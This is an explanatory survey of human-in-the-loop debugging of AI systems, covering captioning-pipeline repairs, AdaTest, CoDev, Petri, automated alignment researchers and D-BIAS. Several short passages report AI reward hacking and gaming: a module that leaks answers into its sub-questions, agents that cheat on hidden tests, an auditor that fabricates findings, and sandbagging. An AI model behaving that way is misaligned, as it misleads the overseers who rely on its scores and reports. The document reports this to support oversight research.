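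Each correction has to resemble something engineers could build. For the detector, workers added objects and activities to the word list and removed others. For the language model, they marked captions that made no sense or weren't fluent, and the software deleted these. They did this without seeing the image, because the language model doesn't receive it either. For the reranker, they saw the image with the ten highest-ranked captions in random order and chose up to three. The software then used the caption workers chose most often.

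The method requires a modular system whose components have clear inputs and outputs. People must also be able to understand the outputs, which they can do with words and captions but not with the lists of numbers inside a neural network.

The components also have to do their assigned jobs, and language models trained together may not. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Bakker, 2026) studied a pipeline in which one module was supposed to split a question into sub-questions for another to solve. During training, the first module started putting the answer into the sub-questions. When Bakker's training method kept it to its role, 86% of the apparent gain in accuracy disappeared. A crowdworker who tidied up those sub-questions would remove the hidden answer, and the repair would probably lower the system's accuracy.

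### What the experiment found

The researchers used 1,000 images from MSCOCO, a public collection of captioned pictures. Five workers rated each caption from 1 to 5, and a caption counted as satisfactory if most of them gave it a 4 or 5.

| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | – |
| Word detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | 18% |
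| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | 50% |

The paper's headline figures of 18%, 3% and 27% are relative gains. The detector's gain, for example, is (68.0 − 57.8) / 57.8, or 18%. The reranker's 27% gain means about 16 more satisfactory captions per 100 images, not 27.

The system's designers had expected repairs to the detector to help more than repairs to the reranker. The reranker has the advantage of running last, so no later component can spoil its corrections, while corrections to the detector still had to pass through the language model. Correcting only the objects raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, but correcting only the activities lowered it slightly, to 57.1%. Given the right activities, the language model sometimes produced nonsense such as "A woman holding an office". Correcting both gave 68.0%, slightly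 less than correcting the objects alone. The drop from correcting only the activities was just 7 images in 1,000, and the gap between correcting both and correcting only the objects was 11. The paper gives no margins of error.

The 3% for the language model measures the value of a filter rather than of a better language model, because workers could only delete bad captions, not write better ones. In one case, the detector had correctly listed "horse", but no caption described the unusual scene in the picture, and deleting captions can't fix that. The reranker repair, by contrast, had people choose the caption that fitted best, which is close to what the final ratings measured.

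A reranker can only choose from the captions it receives. For 19.2% of the images, most workers found no suitable caption among the ten. Wang (2026), in *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking*, found a similar limit in product recommendation. A language model reranker's score fell by 92–95% when it received realistic lists instead of lists guaranteed to include the right product, which some tests use. In the captioning system, repairs to the earlier components also improved the list. With all three repairs, 86.9% of captions were satisfactory, although the original list had contained a suitable one for only 80.8% of images.

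The full set of repairs cost up to $1,850, including $250 for one round of ratings. The language model corrections cost $900 and brought the smallest gain, but developers can reuse them. Applying the same deletions to all 40,504 images in the MSCOCO validation set removed 16.1% of the top-ranked captions.

### Dividing the blame

Repairing one component at a time can miss the effect of entanglement. Ye and Hu (2026), in *From Outcomes to Components*, measure it by comparing four results:

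interaction = both repairs − first repair only − second repair only + no repair

Suppose a pipeline gets 50% of cases right with no repairs, 50% with only the first, 55% with only the second and 80% with both. The first repair would appear to have no effect if tested alone, but the interaction between the two is 80 − 50 − 55 + 50, or 25 percentage points.

Correcting only one part of a repair can make the result worse. In one of Ye and Hu's experiments, language models repaired a faulty database by choosing which rows to change and how to change them. Replacing the proposed change with the correct one made 17 of 108 repairs worse. In all 17, the model had also selected sound rows. The model's milder change did these rows little harm, but the full correction damaged them more.

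*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the credit using the Shapley value, the game theory method behind SHAP. It averages what each component adds over every order in which developers could improve the components. In the example above, the first repair adds 0 points if it comes before the second and 25 if it comes after, so its share is 12.5. The second repair adds 5 points if it comes before the first and 30 if it comes after, so its share is 17.5. The two shares add up to the full gain of 30 points. The researchers applied this method to language model agents with four modules, using all 16 combinations of keeping each module's original model or swapping in a different one.

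The number of combinations doubles with each added component, so testing them all takes a lot of work when people make the corrections by hand. Nushi and colleagues report results for each component alone and for all three together, but not for pairs. They recommend improving the detector and the language model together, based on cases in which the language model spoiled a corrected word list rather than on a measurement of the two repairs combined.

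### What a simulated repair can't predict

A simulated repair estimates how much a system would gain if one component did its job about as well as people do. It doesn't show whether engineers can build such a component, or how much the system would gain from a partial improvement. Nushi and colleagues acknowledge that flawless components are not always feasible. They suggest testing imperfect repairs by using only some of the human corrections, but they didn't try this, and they didn't build an improved component to check their forecast.

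In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show how far a real improvement can fall short of a perfect one. They studied software that could be part of a self-driving car, in which one model estimates distances from two camera images and another uses the estimates to detect cars. These are the results for one of their car detectors, which they retrained for each source of distances:

| Source of the distances | Average precision of car detection (out of 100) |
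|---|---|
| Original model | 39.91 |
| Improved model | 38.75 |
| Perfect distances | 68.06 |

A simulation with perfect distances would have predicted a gain of 28 points, but the new model lowered the result by about 1 point. Its average error was smaller because it was better at short distances, but it was worse at long distances, where most of the cars were.

Wu and colleagues split the error of the later model, beyond the lowest error possible, into three parts:

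excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

The upstream error comes from mistakes or omissions by the earlier model that matter for the later task. The approximation error arises when the later model is too simple to make full use of its input, and the estimation error arises when it has too little training data to learn to do so. A repair increases the total error if it raises one part by more than it reduces the others.

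Each part needs a different remedy. The improved distances also lowered one pedestrian detector's score from 34.42 to 27.64, even though the test covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the distances had become more accurate. This was probably because the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose positions were now noisier. When the researchers trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the improved distances raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20. Nushi and colleagues didn't retrain the later components after a correction, so retraining might also have avoided some of the harm they found.

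### Later uses in pipelines of language models

People can correct the steps of a language model pipeline in much the same way. *AI Chains* (2021) describes a tool that lets users edit the output of one step and see how the change affects the final result. In one task, participants made flashcards for a trip and often removed topics unrelated to travel before those topics could affect later steps. One participant found this easier than rerunning a single prompt and hoping for a better answer.

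More recent studies mostly replace the crowdworkers with known correct answers or a stronger model. *ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents perfect versions of five kinds of information, such as where to edit the code and a test that reproduces the bug. With all five, the agents solved at least 97% of the tasks. When they were given only one kind, the reproduction test helped most.

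The researchers then used information that a stronger agent had found by itself. The kinds of information ranked in almost the same order, but the gains were smaller, partly because the tests that agents wrote fully reproduced the bug only about a fifth of the time. In this case, the simulation was a good guide to what to improve first, but it overestimated the gains.

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, found a case where it was a poor guide even to that. Their customer service pipeline has four modules, which rewrite the request, plan, choose a tool and write the reply. They replaced each module's output with that of a stronger model and had another model score the failures. Replacing the choice of tool helped most. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini, this replacement lowered the average failure score from 3.69 to 1.68.

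But when they tried a real repair, adding five corrected examples to the prompt of the module that chooses a tool, the score got worse, rising by 0.24. The same kind of repair to the rewriting module improved the score, lowering it by 0.19, though that improvement on its own wasn't statistically significant. With a second model, Qwen3-32B, the repair to the tool-choice module did even more harm, while with a third, Llama 4 Scout, it made almost no difference.

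Yoon and Kim suggest that later modules had adapted to the usual errors of earlier ones, but they haven't shown that this was the cause. The two studies also made different comparisons. The coding agents received the same kind of information in both tests, but it was less accurate in the second. In the customer service pipeline, the simulation replaced the module's answers, while the real repair changed its prompt. A simulated repair is probably a better guide to the real one when both change the output in a similar way.

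Software can also learn from past replacements which one is likely to help, an idea that Nushi and colleagues left for future work. *DAAF* (2026) does this for language model agents. It repaired 62.65% of failures, while a language model that read the record of the run and chose the edit itself repaired 35.74%. Its rate of new failures was also lower, at 3.23% compared with 19.35%.

Sometimes the best repair is to change how components are connected. Nushi and colleagues mention giving the captioning system's language model access to the image, but they didn't test it. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested a similar change in pipelines that solve maths problems, where each stage normally receives only the previous stage's output. On one benchmark, a four-stage pipeline using Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0% of the problems, compared with 55.5% when every stage also received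 the original problem.

The effect of extra information depends on which stage gets it. In a pipeline where one stage passed on only a condensed list, giving the problem to the stage after the list worked better than giving it to the stage before, on all seven models tested. On the same benchmark, giving it to the stage before the list was worse than making no repair. In the captioning system, most of the image is lost at the word list, and the language model is the next stage.

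## AdaTest: a language model proposes tests and a person accepts them

A simulated repair can show developers which component to improve, but somebody first has to find inputs on which the system fails. People write these tests slowly and run out of ideas. A language model can write hundreds in minutes, but many will be wrong. AdaTest, the tool Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) present in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, therefore has a language model write the tests and a person decide which ones are valid.

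They compared AdaTest mainly with CheckList, a 2020 method that Ribeiro had also helped to develop. CheckList users write a template, such as "I don't like the" followed by a gap, and a list of words for the gap, such as "flight", "seat" and "pilot". Software then produces a sentence for each word.

### How the testing loop works

A test consists of an input and an expectation about the output. For a model that rates sentences as positive, neutral or negative, one test might be that the model should not rate "I am a racial minority" as negative. Each test has a failure score, which in this case is the model's confidence in the answer "negative". The user organizes the tests into topics and subtopics, like files in folders.

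One round of the testing loop has four steps:

1. The software puts several tests from a topic, seven by default, into a prompt for a language model (GPT-3 in the experiments). It tends to put tests with high failure scores last, where they influence the output most.
2. The language model writes new tests in the same vein, typically 25 to 150 of them.
3. The software runs them all through the target model, which is the model under test, and sorts them by failure score.
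4. The user looks at the top few, accepts the valid ones and sorts them into topics.

AdaTest puts the accepted tests into the next prompt, so its suggestions move towards sentences that the user considers valid and the target model gets wrong. In Chiodo and colleagues' scheme, this is involved interaction, because each answer changes what the software does next. One user accepted a series of negative sentences, starting with "This is not good", which the target model gave no chance of being positive. The model's confidence in "positive" rose to 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good" and then to 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

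Ribeiro and Lundberg's main example starts from CheckList tests on sensitive subjects. One round of suggestions from GPT-3 produced neutral sentences that Microsoft's sentiment classifier rated as negative, including "I am a racial minority". The CheckList tests had revealed no failures of this kind in commercial models. GPT-3 also proposed that "I am tired of being silenced" should not be rated negative, but the user ignored that test because the sentence is negative. The user then opened a subtopic for immigration, where the failures so far were only borderline, and another round of suggestions produced clearer ones, such as "I am an undocumented new hire".

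### A repair that creates a new bug

In the debugging loop, the user retrains the target model on the accepted tests and then tests it again. Ribeiro and Lundberg did this with a sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019. After retraining, the classifier labeled neutral sentences about immigration correctly. But it misclassified many strongly worded sentences on the subject as neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban" and "I am against all deportations".

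The classifier had learned to label anything about immigration as neutral, because every immigration test in its new training data was neutral. A retest with more neutral sentences about immigration would have missed the problem. The second round of the testing loop exposed it by searching for new failures near the old ones, which turned up opinions about immigration that the classifier mislabeled as neutral. The user added these to the training data, and after another retraining the classifier labeled both the neutral sentences and the opinions correctly.

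In the captioning system, repairs did harm because the components were entangled. Here the harm occurs within a single model, because retraining changes weights that many other predictions depend on.

The same thing happened with a model that judges whether two questions are duplicates. After training on duplicates such as "How do I become more patient" and "How do I become less irritable", the model also labeled two questions as duplicates when one asks how to gain more of a quality and the other how to gain more of its opposite. It even did so for pairs that matched "more British" with "less American". None of CheckList's ready-made topics tested for exactly these mistakes.

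Once a model has trained on a set of tests, those tests can no longer show whether it has learned the general rule. This matters less for AdaTest than for CheckList, because new tests take the user little effort.

### How many more bugs people found

Ten people with a background in machine learning and language processing tested two models, the Microsoft classifier and an autocomplete system based on GPT-2. Each person did eight tasks of eight minutes, half with AdaTest and half with CheckList. They started each task with four tests that the model already passed. With AdaTest they found about five times as many failures per minute as with CheckList, not counting invalid tests and near-duplicates. In only one of the 80 combinations of user and task did someone find fewer failures with AdaTest, by a single test.

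CheckList's developers had tested the same classifier on similar topics in 2020 and measured error rates of 0% to 4%. The classifier did have bugs, but they depended on small variations in wording that a template can easily miss. For example, it rated "I really liked this place" as positive and "I really like this place" as neutral.

In a second experiment, 24 people with no technical background looked for harmless political statements that the Perspective API, a service for moderating comments, would rate as toxic. Half were progressive and half were conservative. On each topic, they spent five minutes writing their own statements, with the service's rating updating as they typed, and then ten minutes using AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, but they always used it second, so practice may explain part of the gain. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that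 practice accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would leave a fourfold improvement.

Participants were supposed to use only statements they would be comfortable posting themselves. For the topic that didn't match their politics, they had to imagine what someone on the other side would post. Six more people then checked whether they could see themselves posting the statements. These six validated the statements participants wrote for their own side about twice as often as those they wrote for the other side. The method relies on the user to recognise a valid test, and this result suggests that people are much worse at that when the test concerns a group they don't belong to. A company that wants to know whether its filter silences a particular community should probably have members of that community decide which tests to accept.

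### Whether the repairs held

To test the debugging loop, Ribeiro and Lundberg repaired two versions of RoBERTa-Large, one that detects duplicate questions and one that classifies sentiment. They evaluated both on CheckList's ready-made topics and counted a topic as failed if the model got more than 20% of its examples wrong. Before repair, the question model failed 22 of 53 topics and the sentiment model failed 11 of 39. For each task, they chose six topics with many failures and tried two kinds of repair. In the first, they trained the model on 50 CheckList examples per topic. In the second, they ran AdaTest from five examples until new failures became hard to find, which took about three rounds for questions and four for sentiment.

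In the vast majority of cases, the AdaTest repairs fixed the chosen topics and some others without breaking any. The CheckList repairs often pushed the failure rate above the 20% limit on topics that the model had previously passed. For duplicate questions, the comparison included a third source of training data, Polyjuice, which generates altered versions of existing examples. Thousands of labelled Polyjuice examples fixed two topics and broke one, while about 250 AdaTest examples fixed 11 and broke none.

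They also measured accuracy after training on all six topics, on data like the original training data and on data from elsewhere:

| Task and data | Before repair | CheckList | AdaTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, familiar data | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Duplicate questions, unfamiliar data | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment, familiar data | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Sentiment, unfamiliar data | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

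Repairing models with AdaTest lowered their scores on familiar data by up to one percentage point, and the drop on sentiment wasn't statistically significant. On unfamiliar questions, the model repaired with AdaTest scored 9.4 points higher than the unrepaired model and 20.9 points higher than the one repaired with CheckList. Its score of 53.8% was still poor, since the task has two possible answers and random guessing would get about half right.

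The comparison with CheckList varies both the tool and the number of rounds, because the CheckList data came from a single batch and the AdaTest data from several rounds. When Ribeiro and Lundberg trained models on data from AdaTest's first round alone, those models also tended to get worse on other topics. Repeated retesting therefore seems to account for much of AdaTest's advantage. Ribeiro and Lundberg also made the repairs themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how soon an ordinary developer would stop.

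One product team was building a model to spot tasks in emails and meeting notes, and had already tested it with CheckList and repaired it with training data from GPT-3. In an hour with AdaTest, two team members found many unknown bugs, including some they thought they had fixed. One of them then ran the debugging loop for about three hours. The first repairs caused new errors here too. After learning that "the experiment will be run next week" is a task, the model also flagged "the event will be attended by the dean", an error that was found in the next round.

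On two new datasets, the original model had F1 scores of 51.4 and 54.4 out of 100. The team's own GPT-3 data raised these to 65.6 and 66.0, and the AdaTest data raised them to 77.3 and 76.5. The same language model wrote the examples both times, so the loop probably accounts for the larger gain, though the team also knew its model better by the time it tried AdaTest.

A single round of retraining doesn't always cause new failures. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) built AdaVision, a version of AdaTest for images. They retrained a large image classifier on 600 pictures from topics it had failed, and its accuracy on new pictures from those topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. They also tested it on 19 control topics, chosen to reveal whether it had learned a shortcut. For example, the classifier had mistaken bananas on kitchen counters for microwaves,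 so they checked that it still recognised microwaves in kitchens. Accuracy on the control topics didn't fall. They warn that smaller models may lose more of what they had learned before retraining.

### Bugs that AdaTest left behind

Ribeiro and Lundberg stopped each repair when new failures became hard to find, but the search may just have got stuck while failures remained. A year later, Khani and Ribeiro (2023), in *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, used a new tool, CoDev, to search the six repaired topics about duplicate questions again. In each topic they quickly found about five more kinds of bug, with many failures of each kind.

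CoDev trains a small "local" model on a single topic and compares it with the full "global" model. GPT-3 then writes examples on which the two models disagree. One of the models must be wrong on each example, so whatever label the user gives will improve one of them.

Khani and Ribeiro explain the idea with a simplified model that has three features and predicts a number by adding the weights of the features present. Training selects the weights that fit the data with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose the topic's only example contains features 1 and 2, and the right answer is 2. The local model learns the weights (1, 1, 0). The original training data also has one example, with features 2 and 3 and the answer 2. Trained on both examples, the global model learns (2/3, 4/3, 2/3).

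Both models fit the topic's example perfectly, so an ordinary test would not reveal a problem. But on an input with only feature 3, the local model predicts 0 and the global model predicts 2/3. CoDev shows the user this input. If the user answers 0, the global model retrains and learns (0, 2, 0), which fits all three examples.

Khani and Ribeiro also tested whether repairing a model on one topic makes it worse on a topic repaired earlier. They trained one model on the data for the first topic and another on the data for both topics, then labelled 50 sentences from the first topic on which the two models disagreed.

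| Effect of the second repair on the first topic | AdaTest data | CoDev data |
|---|---|---|
| Topics likely to conflict: broken | 24 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| Topics likely to conflict: fixed | 2 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Similar topics: broken | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Similar topics: fixed | 18 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

These are shares of the disagreements, not of all sentences, so they don't mean that the second repair ruined half of the first. CoDev also started from AdaTest's data and added to it, so it benefited from extra labels. Still, the first pair shows that two repairs can interfere badly with each other even when each looks finished. To address this, CoDev rechecks every earlier topic after each new one and asks the user about any new disagreements.

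It also gives users a more natural point to stop testing. In a pilot with four people, the suggestions got harder as both models improved, until the users could no longer decide on the right answer.

### Who leads the search

AdaTest's users rarely write tests themselves. They can steer the language model only through the tests they accept, and they can't see which tests it treats as similar. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) objected that AdaTest relies on people knowing what to look for at the start, and that the system then quickly takes over.

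Their version, AdaTest++, lets users ask for tests in plain language, such as "Write sentences about friendship". It keeps a map of all topics on the screen, with the number of passed and failed tests in each. Users can also mark a test "Not sure" and return to it later. To help beginners, the researchers watched six experts on algorithmic harm use a prototype and turned their habits into five reusable prompts. The experts often formed a theory from one failure and then tested it. One saw the classifier rate "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that it would misclassify any sentence with a happy first half.

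Six employees of a technology company then used the finished tool for 30 minutes each. Three looked for bias in a commercial sentiment classifier, and three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot based on GPT-3. The failures they found covered 26 topics. For example, the classifier rated "He was born into a poor family" as negative, and the bot cited the Bible as evidence that the earth is round. The language model wrote about 80% of the failing tests for the classifier and 64% of those for the bot.

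No group used the original AdaTest for comparison, so the study can't show that the changes helped. Participants found 0.83 failures per minute, which is within the range of 0.6 to 2 from the AdaTest experiments, but their task was harder because they chose most of their own topics. Rastogi and colleagues say that the benefit of each new feature still needs to be measured.

More control also made it easier for people to mislead themselves. One participant asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons but didn't try neutral sentences about Mormons, which would have shown whether just mentioning the group changed the rating. Two others thought the bot couldn't do arithmetic and didn't save the sums it got right. AdaTest's automatic suggestions are also skewed toward failures, since the software sorts them by how badly the model fails.

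### Whether the person improves on the tool

All the AdaTest experiments compare people who have the tool with people who don't, and they are good evidence that the tool helps. Testing whether the person improves the tool's results would require a version of AdaTest in which software accepts the tests, which Ribeiro and Lundberg didn't run. They had good reason to think it would do badly in 2022, because GPT-3's tests were often invalid and a search for high failure scores favours tests with the wrong expected answer.

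Gao and colleagues came closer to the missing comparison by testing topics that people had found with AdaVision against topics from Domino, which groups a classifier's errors automatically and writes a caption for each group. If a topic describes a real bug, the classifier should often fail on new pictures that match it. For the same large classifier, the failure rate was 28.5% on the AdaVision topics and 7–9% on those from two versions of Domino. The researchers excluded between a third and 62% of Domino's captions because they were nonsense (such as "a photo of skiing at sandal") or left out the object in question.

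AdaVision's users could revise a topic after seeing more pictures. Domino's captions often described what the failures had in common without capturing the cause. For example, "A woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" is a coherent caption, but the classifier failed on only 10% of new pictures that matched it. However, AdaVision's users could draw on five billion images from the web, while Domino grouped errors from a much smaller standard test set. One of the researchers also ran the AdaVision sessions for two of the six object types. Human involvement therefore probably explains only part of the gap between the two tools.

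For text, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AutoTestForge*, removed the person altogether. A language model writes the templates, software fills them in, and five classifiers vote on whether each expected answer is right. The researchers also ran the process with templates that people had written for an earlier tool. They tried the resulting tests on four language models, including GPT-4o. On sentiment, the models failed 35.3% of the tests from human templates and 20.5% of those from AI templates. When the task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same, the AI templates did slightly better, with 38.4% against 34.5%. (The paper's printed averages for this second task leave out one of the four models.)

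Xing and colleagues suggest that AI templates resemble the text language models have trained on, while people come up with stranger cases. But a higher failure rate doesn't necessarily mean more bugs. AutoTestForge also swaps words, and might turn "This is a delicious food" into "This is an acceptable food". If the expected answer stays the same, a model that correctly changes its answer fails the test. An AdaTest user could throw out a test like this. AutoTestForge filters out replacement words that are too different from the original, but this reduces the problem without eliminating it.

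### When models run the whole test

By 2025, models could do much more of the testing loop. That October, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for finding worrying behaviour in language models. A researcher writes a seed instruction describing a situation to try. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any tools over several turns of conversation. A judge model scores each transcript for behaviour such as deception or flattery, and the researcher reads the worst ones.

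The first test covered 14 models and 111 seed instructions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version, has more than 170. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

In AdaTest, a person approves each test before it counts. With Petri, people choose what to investigate at the start and interpret the results at the end. Anthropic considers careful reading of transcripts part of the most valuable uses of such tools, but its announcement doesn't measure how much that reading helps.

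The debugging loop can now run without a person too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 repair ten faults, such as deception, social bias and giving in to a user's false beliefs, in small language models. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw the scores and tried again. A separate check rejected any method that significantly lowered general ability, and a hidden test measured whether the repair carried over to new material. For all ten faults, the top method improved the model's score on the hidden test.

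This study did measure one human contribution, the choice of where to start. Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs an idea from an experienced safety researcher and let the agents in another 30 choose their own. The human ideas didn't improve the results. The best agent methods also beat the best human ideas on all seven faults for which people had submitted ideas. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. All the agents had also read earlier research, much of it presumably by people.

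People still decided which faults to repair and approved the tests that defined success. Those tests needed protection because agents cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs. Some resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others built training data that imitated the test.

### What human reviewers still catch

The clearest measurements of human review come from test sets, where people can check a sample of what the software has accepted. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), software translated tests into Indian languages, corrected them and judged whether they were valid. Native speakers reviewed a random fifth of the tests that passed and found 26.9% of them invalid. They also reviewed all the tests that still failed after automatic correction and found 45.2% of them valid. A person who saw only the rejected tests would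 have missed the more serious mistake, which was accepting invalid tests.

The error rate varies a lot between projects. In *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026), AI agents built tests of spoken Korean, and four bilingual reviewers checked 360 items, with two reviewers for each. They judged 91.2% answerable, even though one objection was enough to fail an item.

Reviewers can judge only what a tool shows them. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an agent searched a large collection of Slovak web pages for junk and text in other languages, for under $3 a run. A native speaker labelled 255 documents to check its findings, and one finding failed the check. The check measured how often the agent was right about the problems it reported, but not how many it missed. The user of the DFKI debugger would have the same difficulty with rules the software had skipped.

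An automatic auditor can also learn to report problems that don't exist. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor model for transcripts that a judge found concerning, and it learned to make up alarming findings. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations, and by including models with nothing to find so that the auditor would learn when not to raise an alarm.

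Even a good AI auditor can leave people with many false alarms to review. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, checked AI auditors against human labels on records of agents' work. The best auditors caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of sandbagging, where an agent hides what it can do, while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless records. If 100 of 100,000 records contained sandbagging and the rest were harmless, an auditor with those rates would flag 80 of the sandbagging records and 4,995 harmless ones. A reviewer would then read about 62 false alarms for each real case.

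Cost pushes organisations towards checking a sample instead. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) estimates that having three people each score 100 conversations with a voice assistant takes about 35 hours of work a week. AI judges cost a few dollars. The paper proposes that people review the two most disputed measures in full and 10% of the rest, which would make it feasible to check 1,000 conversations a week.

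Reviewing a random sample is a good way to estimate how often the software is wrong, but it corrects only the errors in that sample. In the Indian-language tests, people reviewed a fifth of the accepted items. If the rest are like the sample, more than a quarter of the unreviewed items are invalid.

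## D-BIAS: a person chooses which causes of unfairness to remove

AdaTest's users mostly decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. People usually agree on that, but they agree much less about fairness. Software can count how many men and women a model accepts, but a person has to decide whether the difference is unfair and what should change. *D-BIAS* (Ghai and Mueller, 2022) presents a tool for making this decision. It draws a graph of the apparent causal links in a dataset, and the user weakens or deletes those they consider unfair. The software then generates a new dataset for training a model. D-BIAS changes the data before training, whereas FIND removes gender cues from a network that has already learned them.

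### Fairness measures can conflict

Suppose a lender uses a model to decide on loans for two groups of 100 people each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 45 | 30 |
| Would not repay but get a loan | 8 | 12 |
| Total loans | 53 | 42 |

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups. Here the rates are 53% and 42%, a gap of 11 percentage points. Their ratio, also called disparate impact, is 42/53, or 0.79. A common rule based on US law treats a ratio below 0.8 as discrimination, so this model narrowly fails.

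Equal opportunity requires both groups to have the same approval rate among people who would repay. That rate is 75% in each group (45/60 and 30/40), so the model passes. It also passes a stricter test, equalised odds, which adds the same requirement for people who would not repay (8/40 and 12/60, both 20%). But it fails predictive parity, which requires approved borrowers in both groups to be equally likely to repay. About 85% of approved borrowers in group A would repay, compared with only 71% in group B.

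The lender could reach demographic parity by approving 11 more people from group B. But if any of those 11 would repay, group B's rate rises above 75% and the model no longer meets equal opportunity. The model can meet both criteria only if none of the 11 would repay, which would be bad for the lender and probably for the borrowers too.

Narayanan (2025) points out in *Designing for Ethical AI* that no model can satisfy all these measures when the groups differ in how many people qualify. Mim (2025) reports in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* that IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit alone has over 70 fairness measures. Somebody has to pick one, but most of the eight automatic model-building tools Narayanan examined gave users little control over fairness settings.

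### How D-BIAS changes a dataset

D-BIAS works on tables in which each row is a person and each column is an attribute, such as age or income. It builds its first graph with the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of columns. It removes a link if statistical tests find the two columns independent, either outright or after controlling for other columns. It then applies rules to work out which column in each remaining pair is the cause. Finally, D-BIAS fits an equation to estimate the strength of each link.

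The user has to correct this graph, because data alone often can't show which of two variables causes the other, and the algorithm assumes that no common cause is missing from the table. Ghai and Mueller's main example is a sample of 3,000 people from the Adult Income dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census. The algorithm left seven links without a direction and made marital status a cause of gender. Ghai and Mueller reversed that link and filled in the missing directions. After each correction, the software calculates whether the graph fits the data better or worse.

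The user then moves on to the unfair links. D-BIAS can list every path from gender to income, and in this case it found four, which ran through marital status, type of employer and weekly hours. When the user changes a link, the software recalculates the column it leads to:

y = Σ αᵢβᵢxᵢ + ε + Σ (1 − αᵢ)βᵢrᵢ

Here y is the new value, each x is one of its causes, β is the strength of that cause, and ε is a constant. The user sets α with a slider, where 1 leaves the link unchanged, 0.65 weakens it by 35%, and 0 deletes it. Each r is a random number from a distribution with the same average and spread as x, so the formula replaces part of the cause's influence with random noise.

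Suppose women work 36 hours a week on average and men 42, and 70% of the people in the table are men. With men coded as 1 and women as 0, ε is 36 and β is 6. If the user deletes the link from gender to hours, each person's hours become 36 + 6r. Since r averages 0.7, men and women both average 40.2 hours, the same as the average for the whole table before the change.

The software also recalculates every column further along the path, such as income, and copies the rest unchanged. It then rescales the new columns to resemble the originals overall, so that about as many people earn a high income as before.

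Before accepting the new dataset, the user can compare each group's outcomes in the old and new data. The screen also shows two measures of a trained model's performance, five fairness measures, and distortion, which is the average difference between the old and new versions of a record. The user can keep adjusting links and checking the results before downloading the data, a retest that the DFKI design lacks.

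### What the evaluation measured

In the census data, 31% of men and 12% of women earned more than $50,000. Ghai and Mueller deleted the links from gender to marital status, type of employer and hours. In the new data, the figure for women rose to 21% and the gap shrank from 19 points to 6. When they deleted only the link to marital status and weakened the other two, the gap was 9 points.

They also tried a hiring dataset that they had made up, with deliberate bias, and COMPAS, a set of criminal records from Florida used to predict who will reoffend. For comparison, they used the original data with only the gender or race column left out of training. The gaps in this table are in percentage points, before and after the repair:

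| Dataset and attribute | Accuracy | Parity gap | False negative gap | False positive gap | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, gender | 77% → 77% | 11.1 → 1.7 | 14.3 → 1.4 | 6.8 → 3.6 | 6% |
| Adult Income, gender | 82% → 75% | 19.3 → 6.2 | 18.0 → 2.3 | 22.5 → 1.9 | 12% |
| COMPAS, race | 67% → 63% | 12.1 → 11.1 | 23.1 → 0.7 | 16.9 → 1.6 | 13% |

A false negative is a person who has the outcome, such as a high income, but whom the model predicted wouldn't. Equal opportunity holds when the gap in false negative rates between groups is zero. On COMPAS, the repair almost eliminated both error gaps but barely changed the parity gap, so whether it worked depends on the measure.

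The parity gap describes the dataset, not a model's decisions. The software closed most of the gap in the census data by rewriting people's hours, marital status and income. A model trained on the new data would still make decisions about real people, whose records haven't been rewritten, and Ghai and Mueller don't report the parity gap in those decisions. Part of the drop in the error gaps may also occur because the software gives each recalculated record the outcome its equations rate most likely, which makes outcomes easier to predict for everyone.

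The baseline is also easy to beat, because a model can infer gender from other columns when the gender column is missing. Ghai and Mueller made the repairs themselves and didn't test D-BIAS against an automatic method of removing bias. The results therefore show that their choice of links reduced several gaps, but not whether a person chooses better than software would.

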